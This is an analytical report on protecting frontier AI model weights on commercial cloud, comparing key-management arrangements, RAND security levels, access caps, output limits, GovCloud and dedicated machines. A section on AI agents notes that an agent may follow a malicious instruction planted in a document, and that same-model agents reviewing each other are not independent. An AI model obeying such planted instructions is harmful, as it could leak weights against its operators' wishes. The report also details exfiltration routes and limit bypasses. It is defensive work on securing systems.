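Key approval is weaker on Google Cloud and Azure because the storage service usually holds the permission to decrypt. The key team can cut off access to the whole bucket, but it can't allow some readers and refuse others.

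### Four places to keep the master key

The table compares four arrangements on AWS. It leaves aside what the provider's own staff could do.

| Location of the master key | Who can cause decryption | Who can extend that power to others |
|---|---|---|
| With the provider, under its default settings | Anyone with permission to read the file | Administrators of the bucket's account |
| In the bucket's account, under the customer's control | Anyone with permission to read the file and use the key | Administrators of that account, who can grant both permissions |
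| In a separate account | Anyone with both permissions | The storage team and the key team together, if the key's policy lists specific roles |
| In the customer's own key manager outside the provider | Anyone with both permissions, as long as the key manager agrees | The same two teams, subject to any further rules in the key manager |

**Provider-managed keys.** S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 5, 2023. By default, Amazon manages the keys, and S3 decrypts a file for any identity with permission to read it, according to *Demo S3 Encryption*, a lesson from the training site KodeKloud. This protects the files from someone who carries a disk out of a data center, but not from someone who steals a login with access to the bucket, because S3 decrypts the files for anyone using that login.

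**A customer key in the same account.** A customer who creates a key can write its policy, disable it and audit its use. AWS's *Key policies in Amazon KMS* states that by default nobody, including the root user and the key's creator, has permission to use a key. But the default policy on a new key allows administrators to grant access through the account's ordinary permission rules. An administrator who can edit those rules can grant themselves access to both the file and the key. AWS advises customers to tightly restrict who can change either kind of policy. That helps if the account has separate storage and identity administrators, but many accounts have one group doing both jobs.

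When a customer key is kept in a separate account from the weights, a storage administrator controls only the encrypted file and a key administrator only the key. To decrypt the weights, either one needs help from the other team or control of a role that already has both permissions. The key team can also catch some of the storage team's mistakes. For example, an engineer who wanted to replicate the weights into a less secure backup account would first need permission for the replication role to decrypt the originals, which would give the key team a chance to object.

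AWS's *External key stores* describes how a customer can keep a master key on equipment that AWS doesn't control. AWS first encrypts the data key with its own key material, then sends the result to the customer's key manager, which encrypts it again. Neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the data key alone. Requests to the key manager pass through a proxy program that the customer runs, where the customer can apply its own rules and refuse requests that AWS has approved.

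The customer can also disconnect the key manager, after which AWS can't decrypt any more data keys. However, some AWS services briefly keep data keys in memory and can go on using them after the disconnection. An external key is only as safe as the equipment that holds it. AWS accepts key managers that run purely in software, so a company could run one on a badly protected office server.

AWS warns that for most customers the added risk of outages and delays outweighs the security benefit. It recommends a round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds between its data center and the key manager. Delay matters less for model weights than for a busy database, because a server typically loads the weights once and then runs for days. Outages matter more, because the developer can't start new servers for the model if the key manager fails during a surge in demand.

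### Workloads with permission to decrypt

Under all four arrangements, the machines that train or run the model must receive the weights. Anyone who controls one of these machines can request the file in the usual way and receive it in plaintext without handling a key. The request comes from an authorized role, passes both approvals, and looks like any other server start in the key team's log.

An attacker may not need to make the request, because a server usually holds the decrypted weights in its GPU memory while it runs the model. The key team can withdraw the server's permission to decrypt, but this only prevents the server from loading the file again.

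A company can decrypt the weights on the node instead of in S3. In this arrangement, called client-side encryption, S3 stores only encrypted data and never receives the data key or the plaintext weights. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the key service issues data keys for use outside the service. The node can therefore obtain the data key and decrypt the file, but it then holds the key.

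This creates a new risk if an attacker has already copied the encrypted file. A terabyte of outgoing traffic is easy to notice, but the attacker now needs to get only the 32-byte data key off the node. Withdrawing access to the master key afterwards wouldn't help, because the data key alone can decrypt the stolen copy. Client-side encryption is therefore a good choice for a company worried about its storage service, but a poor one if its nodes are the weak point.

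### RAND's key requirements

RAND's requirements for keys become stricter at each level from SL2 to SL5. The requirements at the lower levels concern how the developer stores keys, and those at the higher levels concern which machines may ever hold them.

| Level | What RAND requires for keys | Can a commercial key service meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Encryption of at least 256 bits, authentication before decryption, and all keys in a key management system | Yes, with a key the customer controls |
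| SL3 | Devices that hold keys don't run less secure applications and aren't shared with other organizations | The standard service can't on a literal reading; dedicated or external hardware can for the master key |
| SL4 | Where confidential computing is available, the key that encrypts the weights is generated in the protected hardware and stored only there | No, if the service generates the key and hands it out |
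| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key or obtain access by another route | The standard service can't; a customer can arrange it with an external key |

**SL2.** RAND wants cryptographic protection "beyond just programmatic access control". S3's default encryption uses 256-bit keys but arguably falls short, because permission to read the file is enough to have it decrypted. With a customer-managed key, the caller also needs a separate permission. RAND gives a commercial key management system as an example of where to store keys, so it clearly doesn't expect companies to build their own. A strict reader could still object that the separate permission is another software rule, and that RAND's own example of cryptographic protection is a key generated from a password or an authentication device.

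RAND's SL3 rule against shared machines explicitly mentions encryption keys. AWS's standard key management service doesn't meet the literal rule, because it keeps master keys in hardware that AWS owns and operates for many customers. RAND allows different means to the same goal, so a developer could argue that this hardware is much safer to share than ordinary servers, since other customers can't run their own programs on it. It would be simpler to keep the master key in AWS CloudHSM, which provides hardware security modules dedicated to a single customer, or to use an external key manager with dedicated hardware.

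But dedicated hardware for the master key doesn't protect the data key. S3 is a shared service, and it briefly holds the plaintext data key when it decrypts a file. A developer that takes the SL3 rule literally has to use client-side encryption on dedicated machines, so that the data key never reaches a shared machine.

At SL4, RAND wants the key that encrypts the weights to stay inside the protected environment where the weights are in use. Only audited and signed code may run there, and that code may not output the weights or the key. A hardware security module is protected hardware, but it isn't such an environment because it doesn't run the model. An ordinary key service breaks the requirement when it sends the data key to S3 or to a node. RAND added "when available" to the requirement in 2024 because protected environments on GPUs were new and didn't yet resist physical attacks.

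**SL5.** RAND wants data to be lost forever if its key is lost, with nobody an employee could ask to recover it. Cloud services normally help customers who lock themselves out, and an organization's administrators can usually restore a colleague's access to a key. AWS warns that data encrypted under a lost external key is unrecoverable, so a customer that keeps no spare copy of the key could satisfy this rule. That customer would still be far from SL5, which requires the production weights, as well as their keys, to stay inside specialized hardware. RAND knew of no existing version of that hardware.

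### Three attacks on a separate key account

Suppose a thief obtains a snapshot, or saved image, of a training server's encrypted disk, which holds a copy of the weights. If the thief took nothing else, encryption alone protects the weights. Separate control of the key matters if the thief has also stolen a storage administrator's login, because it prevents that login from using the key.

This protection works only if the customer has encrypted the disk. S3 automatically encrypts the files it stores, but not copies on a server's disk. The thief can also keep the snapshot for years and wait for a mistake in the key's policy. If the company learns of the theft, it can move its own copies to a new master key and then destroy the old one. The snapshot then stays unreadable unless someone has already obtained the data key.

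A malicious storage administrator controls the bucket but not the training role or the key. They can read the weights if the provider manages the key, and probably also if the key is in the same account. If the key is in a separate account, their attempts to download the weights or copy them to another bucket fail at the key approval.

A storage administrator who can't read the current model's weights may still be able to read the next model's. A training job that doesn't specify a key gets the bucket's default encryption, and the administrator can switch that default to a provider-managed key, which would let them read the new weights. The company can prevent this by having every training job specify the key account's master key by its full identifier. AWS recommends the full identifier for uploads between accounts because a short name can point to a different key in the uploader's own account.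 A bucket policy can reject uploads that don't specify the right key, but the storage administrator can edit that policy too, so an organization-wide guardrail has to protect it.

An attacker who runs code on an inference server can read the weights from memory or load the file again. Putting the key under separate control doesn't prevent either. At ten gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy out, so withdrawing the server's permission to use the key would help only if the key team noticed the attack very quickly.

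The key team's log gives weak warning here, and a cost-saving option in S3 makes it weaker. The option reuses a temporary key for a whole bucket, which cuts the cost of requests to the key service by up to 99 percent. The log then contains fewer entries, and they refer to the bucket instead of the individual file. A developer with a few very large files saves little and should probably leave the option off.

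### The grade for key separation

Key separation exceeds the SL2 requirement for keys, which a well-managed customer key in the weights account would already meet. Its main benefit at SL2 is that an attacker who steals a storage login through phishing can't decrypt the weights with that login alone.

Separate control of keys supports an SL3 claim to stop a single insider who works only on storage or only on keys. An outside gang that wants the stored file has to recruit someone on each team. RAND's score for bribery by OC3 attackers corresponds to a success rate of 60–80 percent. If that rate applied independently to each of two people, the chance of recruiting both would be 36–64 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because RAND's score isn't for bribing a particular person on a small team, but adding a second team clearly doesn't make bribery infeasible. An engineer who controls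 the serving machines needs no accomplice, so an SL3 claim also requires limits on what those machines and their operators can do with the weights.

Whether key separation counts as one of SL3's two independent security layers depends on where the key is held. If both approvals run on the provider's control plane, an attacker who takes it over can defeat both. An external key manager would still protect stored copies from that attacker. But an independent layer has to hold by itself, and an external key doesn't stop an attacker on a server that has permission to decrypt. The case for counting key separation is therefore good for backups and old models, which no running machine needs, but weak for a model in daily use.

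Key separation can't bring a system to SL4 while the weights are exposed in use. An OC4 attacker has 100 people and a year to break into just one serving machine, and a developer may run thousands. Even if the developer moves the master key to a vault in its own building, every serving machine still holds the weights in plaintext.

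## Limits on who and what can reach the weights

Separate accounts and keys reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, but they do little to restrict those who still can, such as the engineers who run the serving machines. A developer at SL3 has to stop these insiders too, so RAND's benchmark for that level limits how many people have access, how long they keep it and how much data they can take out.

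### Why insiders count from SL3

On the feasibility scale from 1 to 5, RAND's experts gave these scores to several ways of obtaining an employee's access:

| Way to an employee's access | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access that the attacker already has | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
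| Planting someone among the job applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Blackmailing or threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Because of the scores for OC3, SL3 has to withstand employees who turn against the company, but not recruits sent by an intelligence service.

OC3 also includes insiders who act alone, without being bribed. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, who has few resources but significant access. The threat such insiders pose depends on how much one person can do with a valid account.

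The same limits help even when all of a company's staff are honest. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a login gets the same rights as that employee, and social engineering scores 3 even for amateurs. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders or take over their devices.

For the SL3 benchmark, RAND asks for background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems, and training in how to report suspicious behavior. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data from their organizations. In almost 40 percent of these cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but in most cases colleagues apparently noticed nothing, so a developer also needs technical limits.

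A private company's background checks probably won't expose a well-prepared recruit working for a foreign state. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) suggests giving AI developers wider access to the US government's personnel vetting programs. This would help most at SL4 and above, where the threat model includes planted applicants.

### How many people, and for how long

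RAND sets three caps at SL3:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits output.
- At most 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- At most 20 people may make copies.

People who only send questions to the model don't count toward any of these caps. If the three groups don't overlap, the caps allow 170 people some form of access, far more than the low tens that some of the experts insisted on. RAND argues that more restrictive interfaces to the weights can ease much of this conflict between security and productivity.

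To see how a smaller group reduces risk, suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance per year (an illustrative figure) of taking a bribe or losing their account to an attacker, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that an attacker gains at least one | Chance that an attacker gains at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
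| 300 | 95% | 80% |

If one person can steal the weights alone, the risk is sizeable even when only 20 people have access. If theft takes two people, the risk falls about tenfold for a group of 20 but hardly at all for a group of 300, so small groups and two-person rules work best together. These estimates assume that each person is compromised independently, which could make them too low or too high. One phishing campaign may catch several colleagues, which would raise the risk, but two dishonest employees may never find out about each other, which would lower it.

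RAND adds three rules about how people use their access. Nobody may have persistent access, so people must renew their permissions periodically. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Security staff must review every sensitive action beforehand, even if this causes a significant delay.

Under the SL2 benchmark, "sensitive" already covers any code or configuration file that affects the system's security, as well as the weights themselves. Cloud access policies are configuration, so an engineer who edits the policy on the storage bucket that holds the weights is taking a sensitive action even if they never open the weights file.

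### Turning the rules into cloud settings

Cloud customers can approximate each rule with ordinary tools, though each tool has a well-known gap:

| SL3 rule | Cloud control | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people | One group and one role for each kind of access, with an automatic count of members | Other roles that can take on these roles |
| No persistent access | Roles that people request for a few hours | Long-lived access keys, and permission to renew without asking |
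| Approval by two people | Policies stored as code, which a deployment system applies after two approvals | Administrators who can edit policies directly |
| Security review before sensitive actions | A request that waits for a member of the security team | Emergency roles that skip the wait |
| Access only through permitted interfaces | Private network endpoints, and bucket rules that refuse requests from elsewhere | Endpoints that also lead to outsiders' buckets |

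Suppose a researcher wants to run a diagnostic program on the weights. She requests the role for the output-limited environment and gives a reason. A colleague approves the request, a member of the security team checks the program, and the sign-in system then assigns her the role for four hours. Azure and Google Cloud both sell tools for such requests. On AWS, the customer has to add the approval step, as with approvals for full copies.

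Temporary credentials for an AWS role last at most 12 hours, but a user with standing permission to take on the role can get new ones at any time. To satisfy RAND's rule, that permission has to expire too.

A private endpoint lets a server reach the storage service without a connection to the internet. If the bucket refuses requests that arrive any other way, a thief can't use stolen credentials from a laptop at home. But the storage service handles all its customers through the same interface, so unless the endpoint has a policy that limits which buckets it can reach, a dishonest engineer with access to the server may be able to send the weights through it to a bucket in a personal account.

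RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass approval rules by using a "force submit" option, opening files directly or exploiting a software flaw. In a cloud account, an administrator can bypass a two-approval rule in the code repository by changing a policy on the provider's website. A company can prevent this by allowing only the deployment system to change policies, but anyone who can reconfigure that system can then change policies without the required approvals.

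### Three permitted interfaces

At SL3, even authorized users may not read the weight file directly, because anyone who can read it can copy it. RAND suggests three kinds of interface that let people work with the weights without direct read access.

**Reviewed functions.** The security team certifies a few functions as hard to abuse. Production serving needs only one, which accepts text and returns the model's output tokens or their scores. For fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model further, RAND proposes two functions that only trusted researchers can call. If *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the input vectors and *h* for the output of the model's final layer, they work as follows:

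- The forward function receives *x* and returns *h* = *f*(*W*, *x*).
- The backward function receives ∂*L*/∂*h* and returns ∂*L*/∂*x*.

*L* is the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the researcher wants. The researcher calculates it outside the protected system, so only vectors cross the boundary. The protected system presumably updates the weights itself.

A function can leak the weights without copying the file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. A user could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. A function that lets the user supply any loss is just as dangerous, because the user can write a "loss" whose value reveals the weights.

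Even the forward function reveals some information about the weights. If a model were a single matrix, *h* = *Wx*, a researcher could read *W* column by column by sending vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Real models have many nonlinear layers, which makes this much harder. RAND's experts gave such model extraction a score of 1 up to OC3 and only 3 for OC5. But those scores assume an average company, and the researchers' functions may reveal more than a public interface does.

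**Arbitrary code under an output cap.** Researchers often need to run programs that nobody has reviewed. RAND's security levels allow them to upload code and data to a server that holds the weights if the server limits the total data it returns. The code can read every weight, but the cap prevents it from sending them all out. Anyone with this access could still steal a small part of the model.

With an isolated network, researchers may use the weights freely on computers without outside connections, in a room where guards ensure that no electronic device enters or leaves. This relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers the approach promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

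Ordinary cloud service can't provide such a room, because customers reach their machines over a network. A virtual network with no route to the internet is only a partial substitute. A researcher who works on it through a remote desktop receives a stream of images in which malicious code could hide weights. At five megabits per second, copying out a terabyte this way would in principle take about 19 days. A developer that uses only commercial cloud therefore can't use the 50-person allowance and has to give those researchers one of the other two interfaces.

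This would disrupt current work. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, need full access to the weights and fit none of the three interfaces.

RAND also says the code behind the interface should offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. Its experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 4 for finding existing flaws in machine-learning software, so a large serving program with many outside components is a risk even if no employee can log in to the machine.

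### How much data an output cap lets out

RAND suggests keeping total output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), this is 10 gigabytes. It also suggests limiting a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour, which satisfies the 1 percent limit:

400 KB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of the model

At that rate, it would take about 285 years to copy the whole file. However, RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts:

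50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model

This is 60 times the 1 percent limit. Even a single account could extract 1.2 percent a year. A server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour releases only about 290 megabytes a month, so a researcher couldn't use up the quota on one such server. The two suggestions are best read as separate examples, and only the hourly limit keeps the amount taken from a one-terabyte model within 1 percent.

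A thief may not need the full terabyte, however. A model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte at 16 bits per weight, but versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently and take up only 250 gigabytes. Many models also contain separate "experts", only some of which process each word. If a quarter of the 4-bit version were enough for dangerous capabilities, the thief would need only about 63 gigabytes. RAND recommends treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the actual size, which is 100 gigabytes here.

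| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to copy 1 TB | Share of 100 GB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour in total | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 285 years | 3.5% | 29 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 83 years | 12% | 8 years |
| Five accounts with 1 GB a month each | 60 GB | 6% | 17 years | 60% | 20 months |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 600% | 2 months |

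With the discount, even the hourly limit would let out more than 1 percent of the discounted size in a year. RAND may have meant a lower limit. It says researchers could read no more than about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 890 bits per second. If the limit were 400 kilo*bits* an hour, or about 111 bits per second, only 0.44 percent of the discounted size would leave in a year.

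RAND argues that the quota would make theft too slow to be feasible or useful. This is convincing for one researcher, who would need eight years to take even the discounted model. It is less convincing for five accomplices, and it fails for an attacker who has taken over the sign-in system and can use all 50 accounts. To keep 50 accounts together within 1 percent of the discounted size, the developer would have to limit each to about 1.7 megabytes a month. That is enough for short text results and a few charts, but not for large sets of measurements from inside the model. The experts disagree about whether output limits harm legitimate work, and the answer depends largely on how much of that data has to leave the protected environment.

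The cap also has to apply to the whole environment. Cloud firewalls generally allow or block connections without totaling the data that passes in a year, so the customer needs a gateway that counts all outgoing traffic. Log messages, performance statistics and internet address lookups can all carry data, so the gateway has to count or block them.

An output cap does not protect the weights of a popular public model. If the service produces a million tokens per second in total, at two bytes each, its output is two megabytes per second. Someone who could replace the answers with pieces of the weights could extract a terabyte in about six days. At SL3, RAND therefore lets production serving rely on a narrow, reviewed function, together with monitoring and a limit on requests from each login.

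### What Anthropic did in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes similar limits on access to the weights of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3, but both are meant mainly to stop attackers below the level of targeted state operations.

Anthropic had introduced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth of data leaving the environments that hold weights. It called this measure more experimental than its others, most of which followed established practice. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even after compromising much of the company's other security. The limits had evidently not reached that point in May 2025. The report gives no rates, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

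These limits worked partly as an alarm. Anthropic explained in a shorter announcement that its security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. An alarm allows higher rates than a yearly cap, but someone must respond quickly. At 100 megabits per second, for example, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer and the discounted 100 gigabytes takes about two hours. The company also benefited from having to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could set the limits.

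Anthropic also required any employee who needed access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. These temporary permissions closely match RAND's rule against persistent access, and the second person's authorization applies two-person approval to access as well as to code. Security and related roles made up 5.2 percent of the company's staff, slightly above the 5 percent that RAND asks for at SL3.

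But ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders who matter most at SL3. The standard covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. Anthropic classed anyone with persistent access to those systems, or the right to request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard excludes. The senior researcher with significant access whom RAND describes would fall into that group. Anthropic was also still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Its report is good evidence that a developer can operate such limits, but it doesn't support a claim of SL3 security against insiders. Anthropic said it would continue to improve its bandwidth limits and its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

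### AI agents as holders of access

RAND's caps apply to the number of people with access, but developers now also give credentials to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. An agent that works for a researcher may act through the researcher's own role, so a company could have 100 authorized people and thousands of agents with the same access. These agents wouldn't appear in the cloud's list of roles, because any number of them can use one role at the same time.

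Each agent gives an attacker another target. An agent may follow an odd instruction in a document that an employee might ignore. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 4 for getting a model to execute code through a malicious prompt. They expected this kind of attack to change rapidly and scored it before agents were common.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, and each makes one request a day that requires approval. If each approval takes a minute, the reviewers need 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time people. The company will probably either automate the approvals or take the much safer option of keeping the agents away from anything that needs one.

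Automated approval weakens the two-person rule because two agents that run the same model aren't independent, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. In 2025, Anthropic used its Claude models to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That lets people focus on more important changes, but two people should still approve any change to the code or policies that protect the weights.

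Per-account quotas also fail if each agent gets its own account. At one gigabyte a month each, 30,000 agents could send out 30 terabytes a month, or 30 copies of the model. RAND's text partly addresses this by limiting the number of "accounts or identities" with a quota, which can include agents. A limit on the whole environment is even more robust, because it allows the same total of 3.5 gigabytes a year however many agents use it.

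Agents are best treated as unreviewed code, even when they work for a trusted person. An agent can then call the reviewed functions or run inside the capped environment, but it can't hold a role that reads or copies the file. Each agent needs its own identity so that the log shows which one acted and who started it. Agents that must have broader access should count toward the cap of 100, which would leave room for very few of them.

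### Who can raise the limits

Access limits contribute more to reaching SL3 against insiders than separate accounts or keys do, because they also restrict people with legitimate access. With reviewed functions for serving and a cap on how much data can leave the whole research environment, a dishonest researcher can take only a small fraction of the model each year. Without these limits, the same researcher could copy the entire model in an afternoon, even if the account structure were well designed.

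On a commercial cloud, however, the limits are settings, and a network administrator can add a route around the gateway in a few minutes. A theft that would take 285 years under the cap then takes less than an hour. The administrator may not even need a new route, because an image of a server's disk shared with another account moves through the provider's own systems, bypassing the gateway.

A developer should therefore count everyone who can change the limits among the 20 people allowed to copy the weights, since they can give themselves that ability. They include the administrators of the gateway, the sign-in system, the deployment system and the management account. If a general operations team runs all four, the total could easily exceed 20.

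The developer can make the limits harder to change by putting the gateway in an account that the research and serving teams don't administer, blocking new routes and shared disk images with organization-wide guardrails, and requiring two people to approve any exception. This design supports an SL3 claim against company insiders as long as no one, including an organization administrator, can lift the limits alone. It doesn't restrict the provider's staff.

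The output cap, like the account boundary, doesn't count as an independent security layer while it depends on the provider's control plane. At SL4, RAND requires hardware to enforce the cap, so a stolen administrator login is no longer enough to raise it.

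## Government cloud regions and dedicated machines

Two of the SL3 requirements concern the provider's network and machines, so no arrangement of accounts can meet them. The first is that if a developer keeps its weights on a cloud, the cloud network must be "dedicated to sensitive data (e.g., AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS)". The second is that devices storing the weights, or information critical to their security, must not run less secure applications or serve any other organization.

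Servers rented by different AWS accounts may run on the same physical machine by default, according to *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, part of the manual for Amazon's server rental service.

GovCloud is an isolated part of Amazon's cloud for US government agencies and companies with regulated data. It addresses only the network requirement, because virtual servers there share physical machines by default, as they do in standard regions. Customers can also rent dedicated machines in standard regions, but the network around those machines is open to all types of customers. A developer who follows RAND's wording exactly therefore has to rent dedicated machines in GovCloud.

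### What a government region separates

AWS divides its data centers into geographic regions and groups the regions into *partitions*, which it describes as logically and physically separate from each other. GovCloud is a partition with one region in the western United States and one in the east. Government work classified Secret or Top Secret runs in other partitions.

| Layer | What GovCloud separates | What stays connected or shared |
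|---|---|---|
| Logins | Credentials for standard AWS don't work in GovCloud, or the reverse | Every GovCloud account has a standard account that pays its bills |
| Network | Its regions are physically isolated, with a separate logical network | Its services have addresses on the public internet |
| Provider's staff | Only vetted US citizens administer it | They still work for AWS |
| Customers | AWS admits only US entities that it has reviewed | Those customers share machines by default |
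| Accreditation | US government approval for the most sensitive unclassified work | The approval covers AWS's part of the system, not the customer's settings |

The separate logins are probably the greatest benefit for model weights. AWS rejects an organization administrator's login stolen from standard AWS if a thief tries it in GovCloud. A second organization in a standard region gives similar protection, but a shared corporate sign-in system can remove the protection in either case.

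The developer also has to check how the GovCloud account was created. A company with an existing organization creates the account from that organization's management account, and AWS sets up a new standard account alongside it. Before storing any weights, the developer should find out which credentials and roles remain from this process and who holds them. The standard account also shows GovCloud usage reports, so anyone who controls it can see how much computing the developer uses.

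Only GovCloud customers can use its services, but they can reach them from the internet, so a stolen GovCloud key may work from anywhere unless the developer restricts it. Some labels, such as bucket names, also fall outside the boundary that AWS maintains for export-controlled data, so a developer would be wise not to name a bucket after an unreleased model.

A likely reason RAND mentions GovCloud at SL3 is that this level includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. AWS designed GovCloud for that kind of information. GovCloud also has FedRAMP High approval, the top tier of the US government's main program for vetting cloud services, while the standard US regions had the Moderate tier when AWS wrote its guide to choosing a partition. This approval probably isn't why RAND mentions GovCloud at SL3, since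 RAND's benchmarks ask for FedRAMP High only at SL4.

SL3 also has stricter rules for buildings than SL2, where RAND accepts any standard provider's data centers. Every path to the machines must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards must sweep the premises frequently for intruders (for example, every hour) and routinely for unauthorized devices (for example, every month). RAND wants the developer or a high-end security firm to run this protection, not the building's owner. A cloud customer in any region has to ask the provider for evidence of these measures because it can't inspect the data centers itself.

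AWS says GovCloud offers the "same high level of security" as standard regions and recommends the standard partition to customers who don't have a specific requirement that GovCloud meets. AWS has a commercial interest in not describing its standard regions as less secure, but its advice still suggests that GovCloud's main selling point is compliance.

### Who can use GovCloud, and how many chips it has

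AWS reviews each applicant and accepts US entities that will have a US person manage the account credentials. US persons generally include permanent residents as well as citizens. This requirement doesn't by itself bar a developer's foreign researchers, because AWS lets customers decide who can access their data. A European developer such as Mistral would have to apply through a US entity.

A lack of suitable hardware is now a weaker objection to using GovCloud. In May 2026, AWS (2026) added servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips to the western GovCloud region, only the fourth AWS region to get them. In June, AWS (2026) began taking advance reservations for B200 servers in both GovCloud regions and for the newer B300 servers in the eastern one.

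One reservation covers at most 64 servers for six months:

64 servers × 8 chips × 0.5 years = 256 chip-years

One reservation would be enough to fine-tune a large model but is probably too small to train a frontier model from scratch. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years. The comparison is rough because today's chips are much faster, but current frontier models also take far more computing. A large customer may be able to negotiate more capacity privately.

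Serving a model is easier. Each B200 server has 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, with 440 gigabytes left for the data the model is processing. A B300 server has 2.1 terabytes, according to AWS (2026). A full reservation of either type could therefore run 64 copies of the model, which might be enough for a government agency or a company's own staff but not for the users of a popular public product.

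A private developer that wants to train in GovCloud can't count on most of Amazon's planned growth. Amazon expects to install two million more Nvidia chips across AWS in 2027 and 2028 and to provide 100,000 for US government "AI factories". *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes these as federal facilities, so the 100,000 chips are meant for the government, not private developers. Amazon also plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government computing. *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud for the US* (Maruccia) reports that GovCloud will share that capacity with the Secret and Top Secret regions, and that all of it will serve federal agencies.

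Some commercial models already run in GovCloud. In July 2026, AWS was offering one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models there, with all processing inside the isolated boundary (AWS, 2026). This isolation protects only the copy of the weights in GovCloud. If the developer also serves the model from standard regions, a thief can target those copies instead.

### What stops being shared on a dedicated machine

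A *hypervisor* is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor and the processor's own protections are all that separate a customer's data from the programs of strangers. AWS sells several ways to avoid sharing:

| Type of server | Who else uses the processor and memory | Hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual server | Possibly other customers | AWS's |
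| Dedicated Instance | Only servers from the same account | AWS's |
| Dedicated Host | Only the customer's account and others it shares the host with | AWS's |
| Bare-metal server | Nobody | None, or the customer's own |
| Virtual server with eight GPUs | Probably nobody | AWS's |

AWS says there are no security or physical differences between Dedicated Instances and virtual servers on Dedicated Hosts. They differ mainly in who controls them. A customer can see a Dedicated Host's processors, decide what runs on it and share its capacity with other accounts, while AWS decides where a Dedicated Instance runs.

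RAND's rule also forbids sharing a machine with the company's own less secure applications, which is another reason to keep the weights in a separate account. A Dedicated Instance may share its machine with ordinary servers from the same account, so if researchers run experiments in that account, their code could run on the same machine as the weights. If the account holds only the weights and the software to serve them, only other weight servers can share the machine. Sharing a Dedicated Host with the research account removes this protection.

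Bare-metal servers go further by giving the customer's software direct access to the hardware, which removes the hypervisor as a target. But a hypervisor flaw already matters less on a dedicated machine, where the hypervisor separates only the customer's own virtual servers from each other.

Large AI models may get most of this protection without a special order. AWS's B200 server comes only with eight GPUs, the number on Nvidia's standard server board, so it probably fills a whole machine, though AWS doesn't promise this in its announcement. A developer who relies on this for an SL3 claim should get written confirmation or request dedicated hardware, although AWS warns that not every server type supports this option.

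None of these options makes the surrounding services private. AWS explains that even a bare-metal server uses its virtual networks, network disks and load balancers. The disks matter most for RAND's rule, since a network disk attached to a Dedicated Instance doesn't run on single-customer hardware. A developer could rent dedicated servers for every copy of the model and still store the model's weights on a machine that other companies use.

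The same control plane handles requests for both dedicated and shared servers. If an attacker gets it to attach a copy of the weights disk to another server, the attack bypasses the dedicated machine. Once a customer gives up a machine, the provider may rent it to someone else, so the customer depends on the provider to erase the data on it.

### Leakage between customers on one machine

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. Wrong predictions leave traces in parts of the chip that programs share, and one program can sometimes infer another's data from those traces. Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws disclosed in 2018, allow this. On a shared cloud machine, the two programs may belong to different customers.

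RAND lists Spectre and Meltdown among known flaws that vendors have struggled to repair completely, so installing every update doesn't fully protect against them. Researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws, including a new batch in August 2023. Such flaws can leak data across the boundary between virtual servers, but RAND was uncertain how often attackers had used them and noted that the first weaponized exploit came to light only in 2021. RAND's examples end in 2023, so they don't show how exposed a shared machine is today.

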